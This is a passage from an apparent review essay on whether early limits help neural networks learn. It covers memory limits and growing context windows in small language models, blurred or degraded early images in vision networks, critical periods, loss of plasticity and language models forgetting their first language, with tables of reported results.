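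The later study, *Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, August 2026), compared a *less-to-more* schedule, in which memory grows, with a *more-to-less* schedule, in which it shrinks. The models had two or four layers and trained on 10 million or 100 million words of BabyLM text, with three runs of each.

The study applied both schedules to ALiBi and to the Forgetting Transformer, in which the network learns to give each word a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the influence of everything before it. If four words in a row each have the number 0.9, an earlier word keeps $0.9^4$, or 66%, of its influence relative to the current word. A single word with the number 0.1 would cut that influence to a tenth. How much the model forgets therefore depends on both how many words come in between and which words they are.

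With the Forgetting Transformer, the less-to-more schedule did better on both grammar and predicting human reading times. From the fourth pass onward, its grammar scores were higher than those of every model with an unchanging memory. With ALiBi, the method Mita and colleagues had used, less-to-more did no better on either measure, and neither schedule improved grammar over a fixed penalty.

The success with the Forgetting Transformer therefore gives Elman some support, but it isn't a clean test of lifting a limit. The network learns how much to forget, so it can partly compensate for a weakening limit by learning to forget more. A constant limit also made a large difference by itself. In a follow-up with two-layer models and 10 million words, the Forgetting Transformer scored 63% on grammar without any schedule, while an ordinary transformer scored 55%. Training both for twice as long did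 not narrow the gap.

### A memory that stays short

If a permanent limit helps, the benefit does not depend on starting small. Thamma and Heilbron tested this in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*. Their model was a six-layer GPT-2 with 13.7 million weights. After calculating the attention weights, they multiplied each one by a retention value that depends on distance:

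$$B(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & d < E \\[4pt] 1 - \left(\dfrac{d-E+1}{n-E}\right)^{1/(e\alpha)} & E \le d < n \end{cases}$$

The most recent $E$ tokens form a buffer and keep their full weight, $n$ is the length of the context window, $\alpha$ controls the decay and $e$ is about 2.718. The main version used $E = 10$ and $\alpha = 2$. With a window of 256 tokens, a token nine places back would keep its full weight. The weight would fall to 64% at ten places, 44% at twenty and 17% at a hundred.

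Each limited model had a counterpart with perfect memory, the same starting weights and the same order of training data. Over ten such pairs trained on 10 million words, the limit lowered the prediction error by 0.0135, so the model gave the correct next token about 1.4% more probability on average, for example 10.14% instead of 10%. The improvement was about as large as the difference between two runs with different random seeds, but pairing the runs showed that it was consistent. Grammar scores on BLiMP, a standard set of sentence pairs, rose by 1.0 percentage point, and by 2.3 points with 100 million words of training data.

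Without the buffer, the memory limit made the models worse, and they produced many spelling errors. When memory fades immediately, it disrupts the spelling of any word that spans several tokens.

*Working Memory Constraints Scaffold Learning in Transformers under Data Scarcity* (Madhyastha and Adamcová, 2026) tested a stricter limit and found a larger effect. Each layer of a full-sized GPT-2 small model could attend only to the current token and the few before it. With 10 million words of training data, a five-token window raised the model's BLiMP score from 60.9% to 67.6%. With 100 million words, the same window raised the score only from 71.1% to 72.3%. At that scale, a seven-token window lowered the score from 71.1% to 69.9%, but a nine-token window raised it slightly, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

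A five-token window also restricts a model less than its size suggests, because each layer can pass on what the layer below gathered. Information can travel four tokens further back with every layer, or 48 tokens over the 12 layers of GPT-2 small.

The gains may come largely from learning sooner. Madhyastha and Adamcová trained for five passes through 10 million words and found a gain of 6.7 points. Thamma and Heilbron made about 200 passes through the same amount of text and found a gain of 1.0. The studies used different models and limits, so the comparison is rough, but the smaller gain after longer training would fit the idea that an ordinary transformer eventually learns most of what the limit provides.

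The limit probably gives the model a preference for nearby words. Most grammatical links in ordinary language are short, and a transformer has to learn this from its data. Rohde and Plaut's recurrent networks had such a preference built in, which may be why they had little to gain from a memory limit. Thamma and Heilbron expect the benefit to shrink when a model has billions of words to learn from. They also mention a more ambitious explanation, that a model whose memory of exact words fades has to form abstractions to preserve what the words meant. Their results fit both explanations.

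### Reading times

If a memory limit makes a model more like a person, its predictions should also match human reading better. People slow down at unexpected words, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 p$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave the word. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 64 has 6 bits. The test is how much a model's surprisal values improve a prediction of reading times that already takes into account things like the length and frequency of each word.

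The results conflict. Thamma and Heilbron found that fleeting memory made the predictions worse, both when people pressed a button to reveal each word and when a camera tracked their eyes. But Madhyastha and Adamcová found that most of their limits made the predictions better, especially with 10 million words. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers’ Fit to Reading Times* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2025) had already reported a benefit from ALiBi. Bu and colleagues made the widest comparison, using six collections of reading times and also training models on 2 billion tokens of general text. No fixed limit was significantly better than an ordinary transformer in any of their settings, and hard cutoffs of two to five tokens were significantly worse in all of them.

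The reading-time results are less relevant to starting small than the grammar scores, because reading times reflect how an adult processes a sentence, while Newport's hypothesis is about how a child learns the language. A memory limit could help a model learn even if the model then predicts adults' reading times poorly.

### Short sequences and easy-to-hard ordering

Many successful BabyLM entries have trained on short sequences. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* trained transformers with 125 million weights on 100 million words, cut into sequences of 64 to 8,192 tokens. The best length for grammar was between 64 and 256 tokens. But accuracy at turning invented adjectives into nouns, as "available" becomes "availability", was highest with 4,096 tokens or more, at 90%. The study also tested Mamba, which carries a running summary forward as a recurrent network does. Mamba did best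 with 512 tokens or fewer on five of the six tasks.

The paper presents the grammar result as support for starting small, but each model kept the same sequence length throughout training, so none of them started small. Each update used 64 sequences regardless of their length, so the models with 64-token sequences got 128 times as many updates from the same text as those with 8,192-token sequences. The extra updates could explain the better grammar, even if a short memory gave no benefit.

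Thamma and Heilbron note that the curricula BabyLM teams tried brought no consistent benefit. Simple speech doesn't seem to be especially good training material either. Mita and colleagues cite two studies in which training on speech to children gave language models no consistent advantage, and their own method of growing a model's memory during training helped about as much with Wikipedia as with such speech.

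Curricula have done better in larger models. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) ordered the text from easy to hard in the first part of training, using measures such as reading ease, and then switched to random order. This helped models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, with an improvement of about 3.1% in a run on 100 billion tokens. The result is evidence that starting small can help, although the experiment limited the data rather than the learner.

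### Growing the window of a large model

Developers of large models already lengthen the context window during training, mainly because long windows take more computation. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones in the window, so with a window of 128,000 tokens it makes about 32 times as many comparisons per token as with 4,000. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a model that went through most of its pretraining with a 4,000-token window, which its developers then extended to 32,000 and finally to 128,000.

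Training a model with a short context window first and a longer one later does not necessarily improve its quality. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained on 11 trillion tokens before a final stage extended its context window to a million tokens. Its average score on more than 50 tests fell slightly during that stage. The developers attributed the drop to the change in training text and made up for it by merging four saved versions of the model.

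*SkyLadder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on quality, comparing schedules on the same 100 billion tokens. In most of its experiments, the window started at 32 tokens and grew by one token every eight steps (every two steps for the longest windows) until it reached its full length. The table shows average scores for models with 1 billion weights and a final window of 32,000 tokens.

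| Window during training | Standard tests | Long-text tests |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 throughout | 50.7% | 9.7% |
| Grows from 32 to 32,000 | 54.3% | 13.5% |
| 4,000, then 32,000 for the last 3% of training | 52.9% | 2.7% |
| 32,000 throughout, documents kept separate | 54.0% | 13.0% |
| Grows from 32 to 32,000, documents kept separate | 54.9% | 14.4% |

The growing window improved quality and cut training time by 22%. Switching suddenly to a long window near the end of training was much worse for long texts. Bongard's robots similarly did badly when their bodies changed in large steps.

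The last two rows suggest that most of the improvement came from hiding irrelevant text, which has little to do with Elman's explanation. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of the window's length, so a long window often contains unrelated documents. When the model could attend only to words from the same document, the benefit of growing the window fell from 3.6 points to 0.9 on standard tests.

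The timing doesn't fit Elman's explanation well either. In the runs with a final window of 8,000 tokens, the window stayed below 100 tokens for only about 540 steps, or half a percent of training. After that, it could hold almost any sentence. A window of 4,000 tokens, as in *TuringLLM*, never hides a sentence's grammar.

Zhu and colleagues also found a possible reason why curricula fail. A rival method trained the model on short documents before long ones. It scored slightly worse than no schedule (53.9% against 54.3%), probably because long documents tend to cover different topics from short ones, and books are much more common among them. A growing window limits the learner without changing the mixture of topics, which is an advantage unrelated to memory.

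A network's size is a limit too. By Newport's reasoning, a smaller network might form more regular rules because it has less room to store exceptions. In *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) developed measures of regularity in a network's internal representations and applied them to models with between 1 million and 12 billion weights. Size affected how the models organized information. But comparing small models with large ones cannot show whether a model that started small and then grew would keep organizing information the way a small model does.

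### The control that would decide

These benefits have three possible explanations. A limit could help because it comes early and then lifts, as Elman argued. It could help because it makes the model give more weight to nearby words, in which case a permanent limit could work just as well. Or short windows could help by allowing more updates or more text for the same amount of compute.

Mita and colleagues' results and those of the less-to-more Forgetting Transformer support the first explanation. The gains from permanent limits support the second, and the sequence-length study and current practice are consistent with the third. Less-to-more failed with ALiBi, and the advantage of a narrow window shrank as the amount of text grew. Both results favor Rohde and Plaut. Their broader claim, that a memory limit is unnecessary, seems right for models trained on large amounts of text, but their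 finding that it hinders learning does not seem to hold for transformers trained on as little text as a child hears.

Comparing growing memory with shrinking memory cannot settle whether the timing of the limit matters, because the two models end up with different memories. The shrinking-memory model is tested when its memory is shortest, so it may do badly for that reason rather than because the limit came at the wrong time.

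A better control would apply the same limit for the same number of steps in the middle of training and then lift it. This model and one with an early limit would both finish training with full memory and be tested with it. A third model would have full memory throughout, and a fourth would have a permanent limit. All four would train on the same text, with the same number of tokens per update and separately tuned learning rates, until they stopped improving.

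If Elman is right, the model with the early limit should do best. If the benefit comes from a preference for nearby words, the model with the permanent limit should do at least as well. If the limit only reduces the compute needed for training, the model with full memory should catch up, as Rohde and Plaut would also expect.

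## Do blurred early images improve artificial vision?

Image-recognition networks rely heavily on texture. A patch of wrinkled grey skin is usually enough to identify an elephant, so a network trained on ordinary photographs rarely needs the animal's outline. Relying on texture fails when snow or a bad lens hides it. Blurring the pictures used early in training might reduce this reliance, since blur hides fine texture but leaves the outline. Researchers disagree about whether a network keeps what it learned from blurred pictures once it trains on sharp ones, and whether the blurred pictures have to come first.

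### What blur removes

Most networks in these experiments are *convolutional*. Their first layer consists of filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture. A filter responds wherever the patch beneath it resembles the filter's pattern, and later layers combine these responses over larger areas. In AlexNet, a first-layer filter usually covers 11 by 11 pixels of a picture about 224 pixels wide.

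To blur a picture, a program replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, whose width $\sigma$ sets the strength of the blur. If a pattern of stripes repeats every $p$ pixels, the blur multiplies its contrast by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}.$$

A blur with $\sigma = 4$ pixels removes more than 99% of the contrast from stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, but only 18% from stripes that repeat every 40 pixels. An 11-pixel filter covers only about a quarter of a 40-pixel cycle, which is little more than a gradual change from dark to light. The network therefore has to combine information from a wider area to recognize anything in the blurred image.

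### Faces in four orders

Vogelsang and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 with a network that learned to recognize faces, as a model of children who gain sight after cataract surgery. Healio's *Initial blurry vision in infants fundamental to normal visual development* (2019) describes a large database of facial images, which the network saw in different orders. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, summarize the outcome:

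| Training images | Faces the network could recognize afterwards |
|---|---|
| Sharp throughout | Sharp |
| Blurred throughout | Blurred |
| Sharp, then blurred | Blurred |
| Blurred, then sharp | Both, over a wide range of blur |

Networks that began with blurred faces also had filters that gathered information from larger areas. The last two rows suggest that forgetting happens in only one direction. The network that finished on blurred faces lost its ability to recognize sharp ones, but the network that finished on sharp faces could still recognize blurred ones. This is possibly because a sharp face still contains the coarse patterns of a blurred one, so coarse filters remain useful after the switch. A blurred face lacks the detail that fine filters respond to.

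Katzhendler and Weinshall objected in *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* (2019), a letter to the same journal. They argued that the experiment essentially showed that a network does better on a test with several levels of blur if it was trained on several levels. Using the same kind of network and the same data, but a method they considered more suitable, they found no harm from starting with sharp images. They also tested whether larger filters could explain the children's difficulties, and again found no advantage in starting with blur. In *Response to Katzhendler and Weinshall* (2019), Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues maintained that early degradation may be adaptive.

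The objection is strong because neither the 2018 experiment nor the group's later one on colour included a mixture of both kinds of image throughout training.

### Objects and the case for a mixture

The result for faces did not carry over to objects. In *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, Jang and Tong (2021) trained networks on either faces or objects while gradually reducing the blur. At the end, the networks trained on faces could still recognize blurred faces, but those trained on objects could not recognize blurred objects. They later explained that a network trained this way on objects can recognize blurred ones at first, but quickly loses the ability as it comes to rely on fine detail, which works better on sharp pictures. Perhaps fine detail adds less for telling faces apart.

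Yoshihara and colleagues compared a blurred-to-sharp sequence with a mixture of blurred and sharp pictures. They trained AlexNet on about 40,500 photographs of objects in 16 categories, with eight runs per condition. For the mixture, they blurred a random half of the pictures in every batch. For the sequence, they started with a blur of 4 pixels and reduced it by one pixel every ten passes, so the last 20 of the 60 passes used only sharp pictures.

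The network trained on the mixture tolerated blur about as well as people who did the same task online. The network trained on the sequence was barely better than one trained only on sharp pictures, and training it for up to twice as long or with different learning rates did not help.

Even the mixture had a narrow effect. In one test, the researchers greyed out alternate squares of each picture, which leaves the overall layout visible. People lose little accuracy on such pictures, but networks lose a lot, and neither kind of blur training changed that. Tolerance of blur also transferred poorly between categories. When the researchers left one category's blurred pictures out of training, the network recognized only 19% of them, compared with 78% for the categories it had seen both blurred and sharp. When they left out the blurred pictures of half the categories, the figure fell to 5%, about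 what guessing would give.

Mixing blurred pictures with clear ones in training is more useful when the blur is stronger. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight network designs on grey pictures with five levels of blur, from none to 8 pixels, all equally common throughout training. These networks were significantly more accurate than ones trained on clear pictures for 14 of 19 kinds of image damage, including several kinds of random noise absent from training. They were no more accurate on fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast. A milder mixture, in which 69% of the pictures were clear, brought smaller gains. Jang and Tong recommend adding some blurred pictures, in no particular order, to the training of most vision systems.

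Jinsi and colleagues tested whether early blur has a different benefit, helping a network learn the categories themselves. They trained ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, on ecoset, a large set of photographs in more than 500 everyday categories such as "dog" and "truck". The blur began at 5 pixels and disappeared over the first 50 passes. With grey pictures, the network that started with blur became more accurate than one trained on sharp pictures throughout. The advantage remained when both were then trained on sharp pictures to recognise finer categories, such as breeds of dog.

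With colour pictures, early blur brought almost no benefit, and the colour networks were more accurate than the grey ones anyway. The effect also weakened when the researchers adjusted the learning rate on a schedule during training. This resembles Rohde and Plaut's objection to Elman, that starting small mainly helps a network whose training is poorly tuned. Jinsi and colleagues suggest that the better-tuned network had less room to improve. So a developer who already uses colour and a good learning-rate schedule has little reason to expect higher accuracy from early blur.

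### Contrast matters more than blur

Newborns are limited in colour vision and sensitivity to contrast as well as sharpness. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) simulated the development of all three together. They fitted curves to decades of measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, then used the curves to degrade each training picture according to a simulated age. The pictures became less blurred and less grey as that age rose.

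For contrast, their program broke each picture down into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and deleted every pattern whose strength fell below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\;1)}$$

Here $t$ is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern in the picture, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\beta$ controls how severe the limit is at birth, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly it eases. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and $C_t = 0$, for example, the program deletes every pattern less than a ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest one. The program deletes nothing when $C_t$ reaches 1.

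The main test used pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. A network's *shape bias* is the share of its recognizable answers that follow the outline:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Adults score about 0.96, and networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4. The measure ignores answers that match neither the outline nor the surface, so a network can score well while naming few objects correctly.

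Lu and colleagues tried many settings on a small set of images, then applied the settings they chose, unchanged, to ecoset's 1.5 million photographs. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp colour pictures | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Staged, with settings chosen for accuracy | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Staged, with balanced settings | 0.83 | 58.7% |

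A third version, with settings chosen to favor shape, reached a shape bias of 0.90. A developer could therefore double the shape bias without losing accuracy, but a network with close to human levels of shape bias recognized fewer ordinary photographs. Shape bias also rose with two other collections of photographs and with eight other network designs, including transformers.

Lu and colleagues then staged each limit separately and in every combination, with one run of each. Staging contrast alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, while staging sharpness alone raised it only to 0.41. Staging sharpness and colour together raised it to 0.44, and staging all three limits raised it to 0.85. They argue that the strong coarse patterns in a picture carry the outlines of objects, while the weak ones mostly carry texture. A contrast limit keeps only the strong patterns, but blur keeps both. This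 may be why studies that staged only blur found small gains in shape bias.

On pictures with severe noise, blur or bad weather, the balanced version was also about twice as accurate as the network trained on sharp pictures. It was more resistant to *adversarial attacks*, which are tiny changes to a picture calculated to fool the network. Under the strongest version of one such attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the network trained on sharp pictures. The usual defence, training a network on adversarial pictures, took more than four times as much computing time. It worked well against similar attacks but less well than staged training against random noise.

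In another test, each scene as a whole formed a hidden shape, such as a cat made of buildings. The version with settings chosen for shape identified 36% of the hidden shapes, while a network with ordinary training identified 9%. A network trained on pictures with swapped textures identified only 14%, even though that method is known for producing a high shape bias. The aeroplane test alone can therefore be a misleading measure of how well a network uses shape.

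### Adding smooth change over time

An infant also sees objects turn and move gradually, while most networks learn from unrelated still pictures. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined this smooth change, which continues throughout training, with staged colour and sharpness in a method called CATDiet. Their networks learned without labels, by learning to represent two altered versions of a picture similarly. CATDiet also treats neighbouring video frames as versions of the same thing.

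The networks first learned from videos that circled about 4,500 objects in ten categories. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on top of each network and tested it on clean pictures and on pictures with 15 kinds of damage. They measured robustness by *corruption error*, which compares a network's mistakes on damaged pictures with AlexNet's. A score of 100 means the network did as badly as AlexNet, and lower scores are better.

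| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Staged colour only | 68.5% | 84.8 |
| Staged sharpness only | 55.8% | 86.9 |
| Smooth change only | 60.9% | 86.2 |
| All three (CATDiet) | 72.9% | 72.0 |

Staged sharpness was the least useful part on both measures, much as in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

Cai and colleagues developed CombDiet for practical use. It uses CATDiet for the first 30% of training, then switches to standard training but keeps the smooth-change objective. They applied it to about 35,000 frames from a camera worn on one child's head. A ResNet trained this way with a learning method called SimCLR recognized 63% of the objects in the child's surroundings, compared with 55% for standard training.

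The gains were less consistent elsewhere. A ResNet trained with another method, DINO, on videos of 50 kinds of object reached 80% accuracy with CombDiet and 85% with standard training. With CombDiet, it was also worse at judging which of two objects was nearer (69% against 76%). Shape bias stayed far below human levels, at 45% or less for all the networks trained on the child's video. The SimCLR ResNet recognized fewer black silhouettes after CombDiet than after standard training (41% against 54%), although that test covered only three categories.

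### Order or mere presence

Jinsi and colleagues did not test whether the order matters, since they had no shuffled or reversed condition. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* had none either. It trained AlexNet for 100 passes on blurred grey pictures and then 100 on sharp colour ones. This network had a stronger shape bias than one trained only on sharp colour pictures. Removing the filters least sensitive to colour, fewer than a quarter of those in the first layer, eliminated the bias. The bias therefore depended on those filters, but training on a mixture of the two kinds of picture might have produced similar ones.

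Lu and colleagues tested a shuffled version, which used the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in random order. In three runs of each version, the network trained in the natural order had a consistently higher shape bias than the one trained in shuffled order from a simulated age of about 20 months. Their ordinary network was also trained on some blurred and grey pictures, because the standard random alterations to its training data included both. Occasional mild degradation was therefore not enough to produce a strong shape bias.

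However, the shuffled network's training differs somewhat from the mixture that Yoshihara and colleagues used, in which every batch contains both clear and degraded images. Lu and colleagues' program assigns one simulated age to each pass through the data, so with shuffling, all the images can be clear in one pass and degraded in the next. The comparison also covered only shape and texture, so it doesn't show whether the natural order caused the resistance to noise and attacks.

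Cai and colleagues ran both controls. These are the corruption errors for staged colour, again with SimCLR and a ResNet:

| Order of training pictures | Corruption error |
|---|---|
| Grey to colour | 84.8 |
| Same pictures, shuffled | 87.3 |
| Full colour throughout | 90.8 |
| Colour to grey | 94.1 |

Starting with grey lowered the error by 6.0 points compared with full colour, while showing the pictures in shuffled order lowered it by 3.5 points. More than half of the benefit therefore came from including less colourful pictures, and the rest came from their order. The reversed network did worst, but its last passes were on nearly grey pictures, so the result may partly reflect its most recent training.

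CombDiet avoids that problem because every network finishes training on standard pictures. In the shuffled version, only the first 30% of training was out of order. The table shows corruption errors for a ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on the child's video.

| Method and network | Natural order first | Shuffled first | Standard throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet | 77.1 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
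| SimCLR, ViT | 79.0 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| DINO, ResNet | 80.4 | 100.3 | 91.8 |
| DINO, ViT | 76.0 | 81.0 | 79.6 |

Here the shuffled pictures barely helped, and in three of the four cases the network did slightly or considerably worse than with standard training. This is the best evidence that order matters, but it has two weaknesses. First, Cai and colleagues describe the second phase of the shuffled version only as standard training, whereas CombDiet kept the smooth-change objective. If the shuffled networks lacked that objective, order was not the only difference. Second, shuffling seems to make DINO unstable. With the videos of 50 kinds of object, one set of shuffled networks reached only 17% accuracy, while CombDiet and standard training both reached about 80%. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from failed training rather than a useful early stage.

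Whether the order of training images helps seems to depend on what the developer wants from the network. For recognizing blurred objects, mixing blurred and sharp pictures until the end of training works better, because a network that moves on to sharp pictures forgets the blurred ones. For shape bias, the natural order did better than a shuffled one in Lu and colleagues' experiment, but a mixture can also work. Jang and Tong's mixture of grey pictures with strong blur led networks to choose shape over texture more than 60% of the time, compared with 41% for Lu and colleagues' network with staged blur alone. This comparison is rough because the networks and the strength of the blur differed. Contrast produced most of the shape bias in the staged networks, so a fairer test would put every level of contrast into every batch to see whether a mixture produces just as much.

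## Does early training leave a lasting mark on a network?

An early limit can shape the final network only if later training does not erase its effects. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested this in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* by giving a network the equivalent of a childhood cataract and then removing it. They found damage that further training did not repair. Language models, by contrast, can lose almost everything they learned first.

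### Blur that training could not undo

Achille and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Early in training, they shrank each picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. However long this blurred phase lasted, they then trained the network on sharp pictures for another 160 passes through the data, so that it had at least as much sharp training as a network trained only on sharp pictures.

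When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final network made up to three times as many errors. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 passes but began at different times. It did the most harm around pass 30, when the network would normally be improving fastest, and little or none later, so the early passes were a critical period in the strict sense.

Other early disturbances did less harm. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or scrambled category names recovered fully. Pictures of random noise did some lasting damage, but less than blur, even though they contain no information about objects. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur did more harm because the network learned from it that pictures have no fine detail, whereas it learned nothing from noise. Elman's XOR network had a similar problem, since its early examples supported a wrong rule.

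The critical period does not seem to be caused by the falling learning rate, though that would be a simpler explanation. The rate fell by 3% with every pass, so a network whose blur lasted 100 passes began its sharp training with steps only about 5% of their original size. When Achille and colleagues kept the rate constant instead, the critical period lasted longer but otherwise looked much the same.

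### Measuring information in the weights

To find out what had changed inside the network, they measured how much its answers depend on each weight. If someone changes a weight by a small amount $\delta$, the network's predicted probabilities shift by an amount proportional to $F\delta^2$, where

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial w}\right)^2\right]$$

is the weight's *Fisher information*. Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to answer $y$ for picture $x$, and the average runs over pictures and over answers drawn from the network's own predictions. A weight with $F$ near zero could change or disappear with little effect.

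Summed over all the weights, this quantity rose steeply early in training and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving slowly. The harm done by blur rose and fell with it. In a network trained on sharp pictures, the middle layers held most of the information. After 100 passes through blurred pictures, the top layers held most of it, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the blur ended. When the blur ended sooner, the network could still partly reorganize.

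Achille and colleagues interpret the fall in Fisher information as the network discarding connections it does not need, which leaves it less able to adapt. But some of the fall may just reflect the network's growing confidence. For a network with one yes-or-no output, the Fisher information of a weight is $p(1-p)a^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "yes" and $a$ is the activity of the sending unit. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, this falls from $0.25a^2$ to about $0.01a^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is also the slope that made Elman's trained units hard to change.

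Lasting damage from blur may be compatible with the robustness gains other groups found after degrading early images. Achille and colleagues tested accuracy on sharp pictures, where fine detail is useful. A network that relies less on detail should do worse on those pictures and better on ones where damage or a misleading texture makes the detail unreliable, as Lu and colleagues' balanced network did. The blur in the CIFAR-10 experiment was also severe, leaving 64 of 1,024 pixels, and it ended abruptly.

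Early training may permanently change how a network works even if the network loses the ability it was taught. In Jang and Tong's experiments, networks first trained on blurred objects soon lost the ability to recognize them. A developer who hopes to teach values early therefore needs more than evidence that early training leaves some trace.

### Loss of plasticity

Even an unbiased early sample can do harm. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of a picture collection until they stopped improving, then on the whole collection. They compared these "warm-started" networks with networks trained on the whole collection from the start. The table shows accuracy on new pictures.

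| Collection and learner | Everything from the start | Half first, then everything |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep network (ResNet) | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers, ResNet | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The warm-started ResNets fitted their training pictures as well as the others but did worse on new ones, especially in the harder collections. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause harm. Warm-starting hardly hurt logistic regression, a simple method whose error landscape has only one valley. Training there ends in the same place wherever it starts, so early training can have a lasting effect only in a more complicated landscape.

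*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to benefit from new data. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) distinguishes two forms. In the first, small networks often become unable to fit new data after long training. In the second, modern networks that start on part of the data can generally still fit the rest, but they generalize worse. Randomly altering the training pictures, a step Ash and Adams left out, reduced the problem considerably.

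Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes that closed the gap, but those networks took about as long to train as networks started from scratch. Their final weights also bore little relation to their starting weights, so they seem to have done well by losing what they had learned in the first stage.

A better remedy was to shrink every weight and add a little random noise before the second stage:

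$$w_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, w_{\text{old}} + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

Shrinking a network's weights lowers its confidence without necessarily changing its answers. In a three-layer network with the ReLU activation function and no constants added to its units' inputs, multiplying all the weights by 0.6 reduces the gap between the scores of two possible answers to $0.6^3$, or 22%, of its former size. If the network gave the higher-scoring answer a probability of 99.8% before, it now gives it about 79%. The old examples therefore produce sizeable errors again. In an ordinary warm start, the new examples change the weights much more than the old ones do, and shrinking evens this out.

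Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because an agent's behaviour determines what data it collects next. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated four-legged robot take 100 steps, then updated its networks 100,000 times on that experience alone. The robot did not recover even after almost a million further steps of normal training.

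Poor data could explain the failure, since a robot that runs badly collects few examples of good running. The researchers tested this on a less extreme case, an agent that had failed because it made nine updates per step. They gave its stored experience to a fresh copy, which learned quickly. The data had been good enough, but the first agent could no longer learn from it.

Their remedy was to periodically reset the network's last layers, or the whole network if it was small, to random values while keeping the stored experience. Resets raised a summary score by 26% on a set of Atari games, and by 31% and 34% for two algorithms on simulated movement tasks. Deleting the stored experience as well greatly reduced performance. A reset therefore works by discarding what the agent learned from its early data and letting it learn from the same data again. Ngo's proposal to remove an agent's dangerous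 early habits relies on a similar separation between experience and what the agent learned from it, although a reset would also remove good habits, which the agent would have to learn again.

### Language models that forget their first language

Adults usually learn a second language less well than children do, but when they move abroad they rarely lose their first language entirely. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in two types of transformer. They trained the models on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens per language and six passes through each. Some models alternated between the languages from the beginning, while others finished the first before starting the second.

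The models showed the opposite of the human pattern. Those that started English late ended up as good at it as those that had alternated between the two languages from the beginning, or slightly better. They also lost nearly all of their first language. Training for 48 passes per language instead of six did not reduce this loss. Models that kept training on their first language while they learned the second did not lose it.

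Constantinescu and colleagues could produce a more human pattern by making the models stiffer. After the first language, they added a penalty to the error:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{second}}(w) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

Here $w_i^*$ is a weight's value at the end of the first language, $F_i$ is its Fisher information for that language, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is therefore larger for moving weights that matter to the first language. With this penalty, the models kept much of their first language but learned the second less well, and when the penalty was very strong, they hardly learned the second.

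These results are evidence against the idea that learning inevitably makes a learner rigid. Elman's small networks did become rigid, but Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough spare capacity to avoid becoming rigid. The results fit the view that biological maturation closes the critical period in humans, but are only weak evidence for it.

These results need not conflict with the damage from early blur. German is useful preparation for English, whereas blurred pictures did not train the network to detect fine detail. Even training first on Java, a programming language, prepared models for English grammar better than training first on most natural languages did.

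Language models are not perfectly flexible either, and longer pretraining can make later training less effective. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a model with a billion weights did over 2% worse on several standard tests after instruction training when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion.

### Early exposure and resistance to fine-tuning

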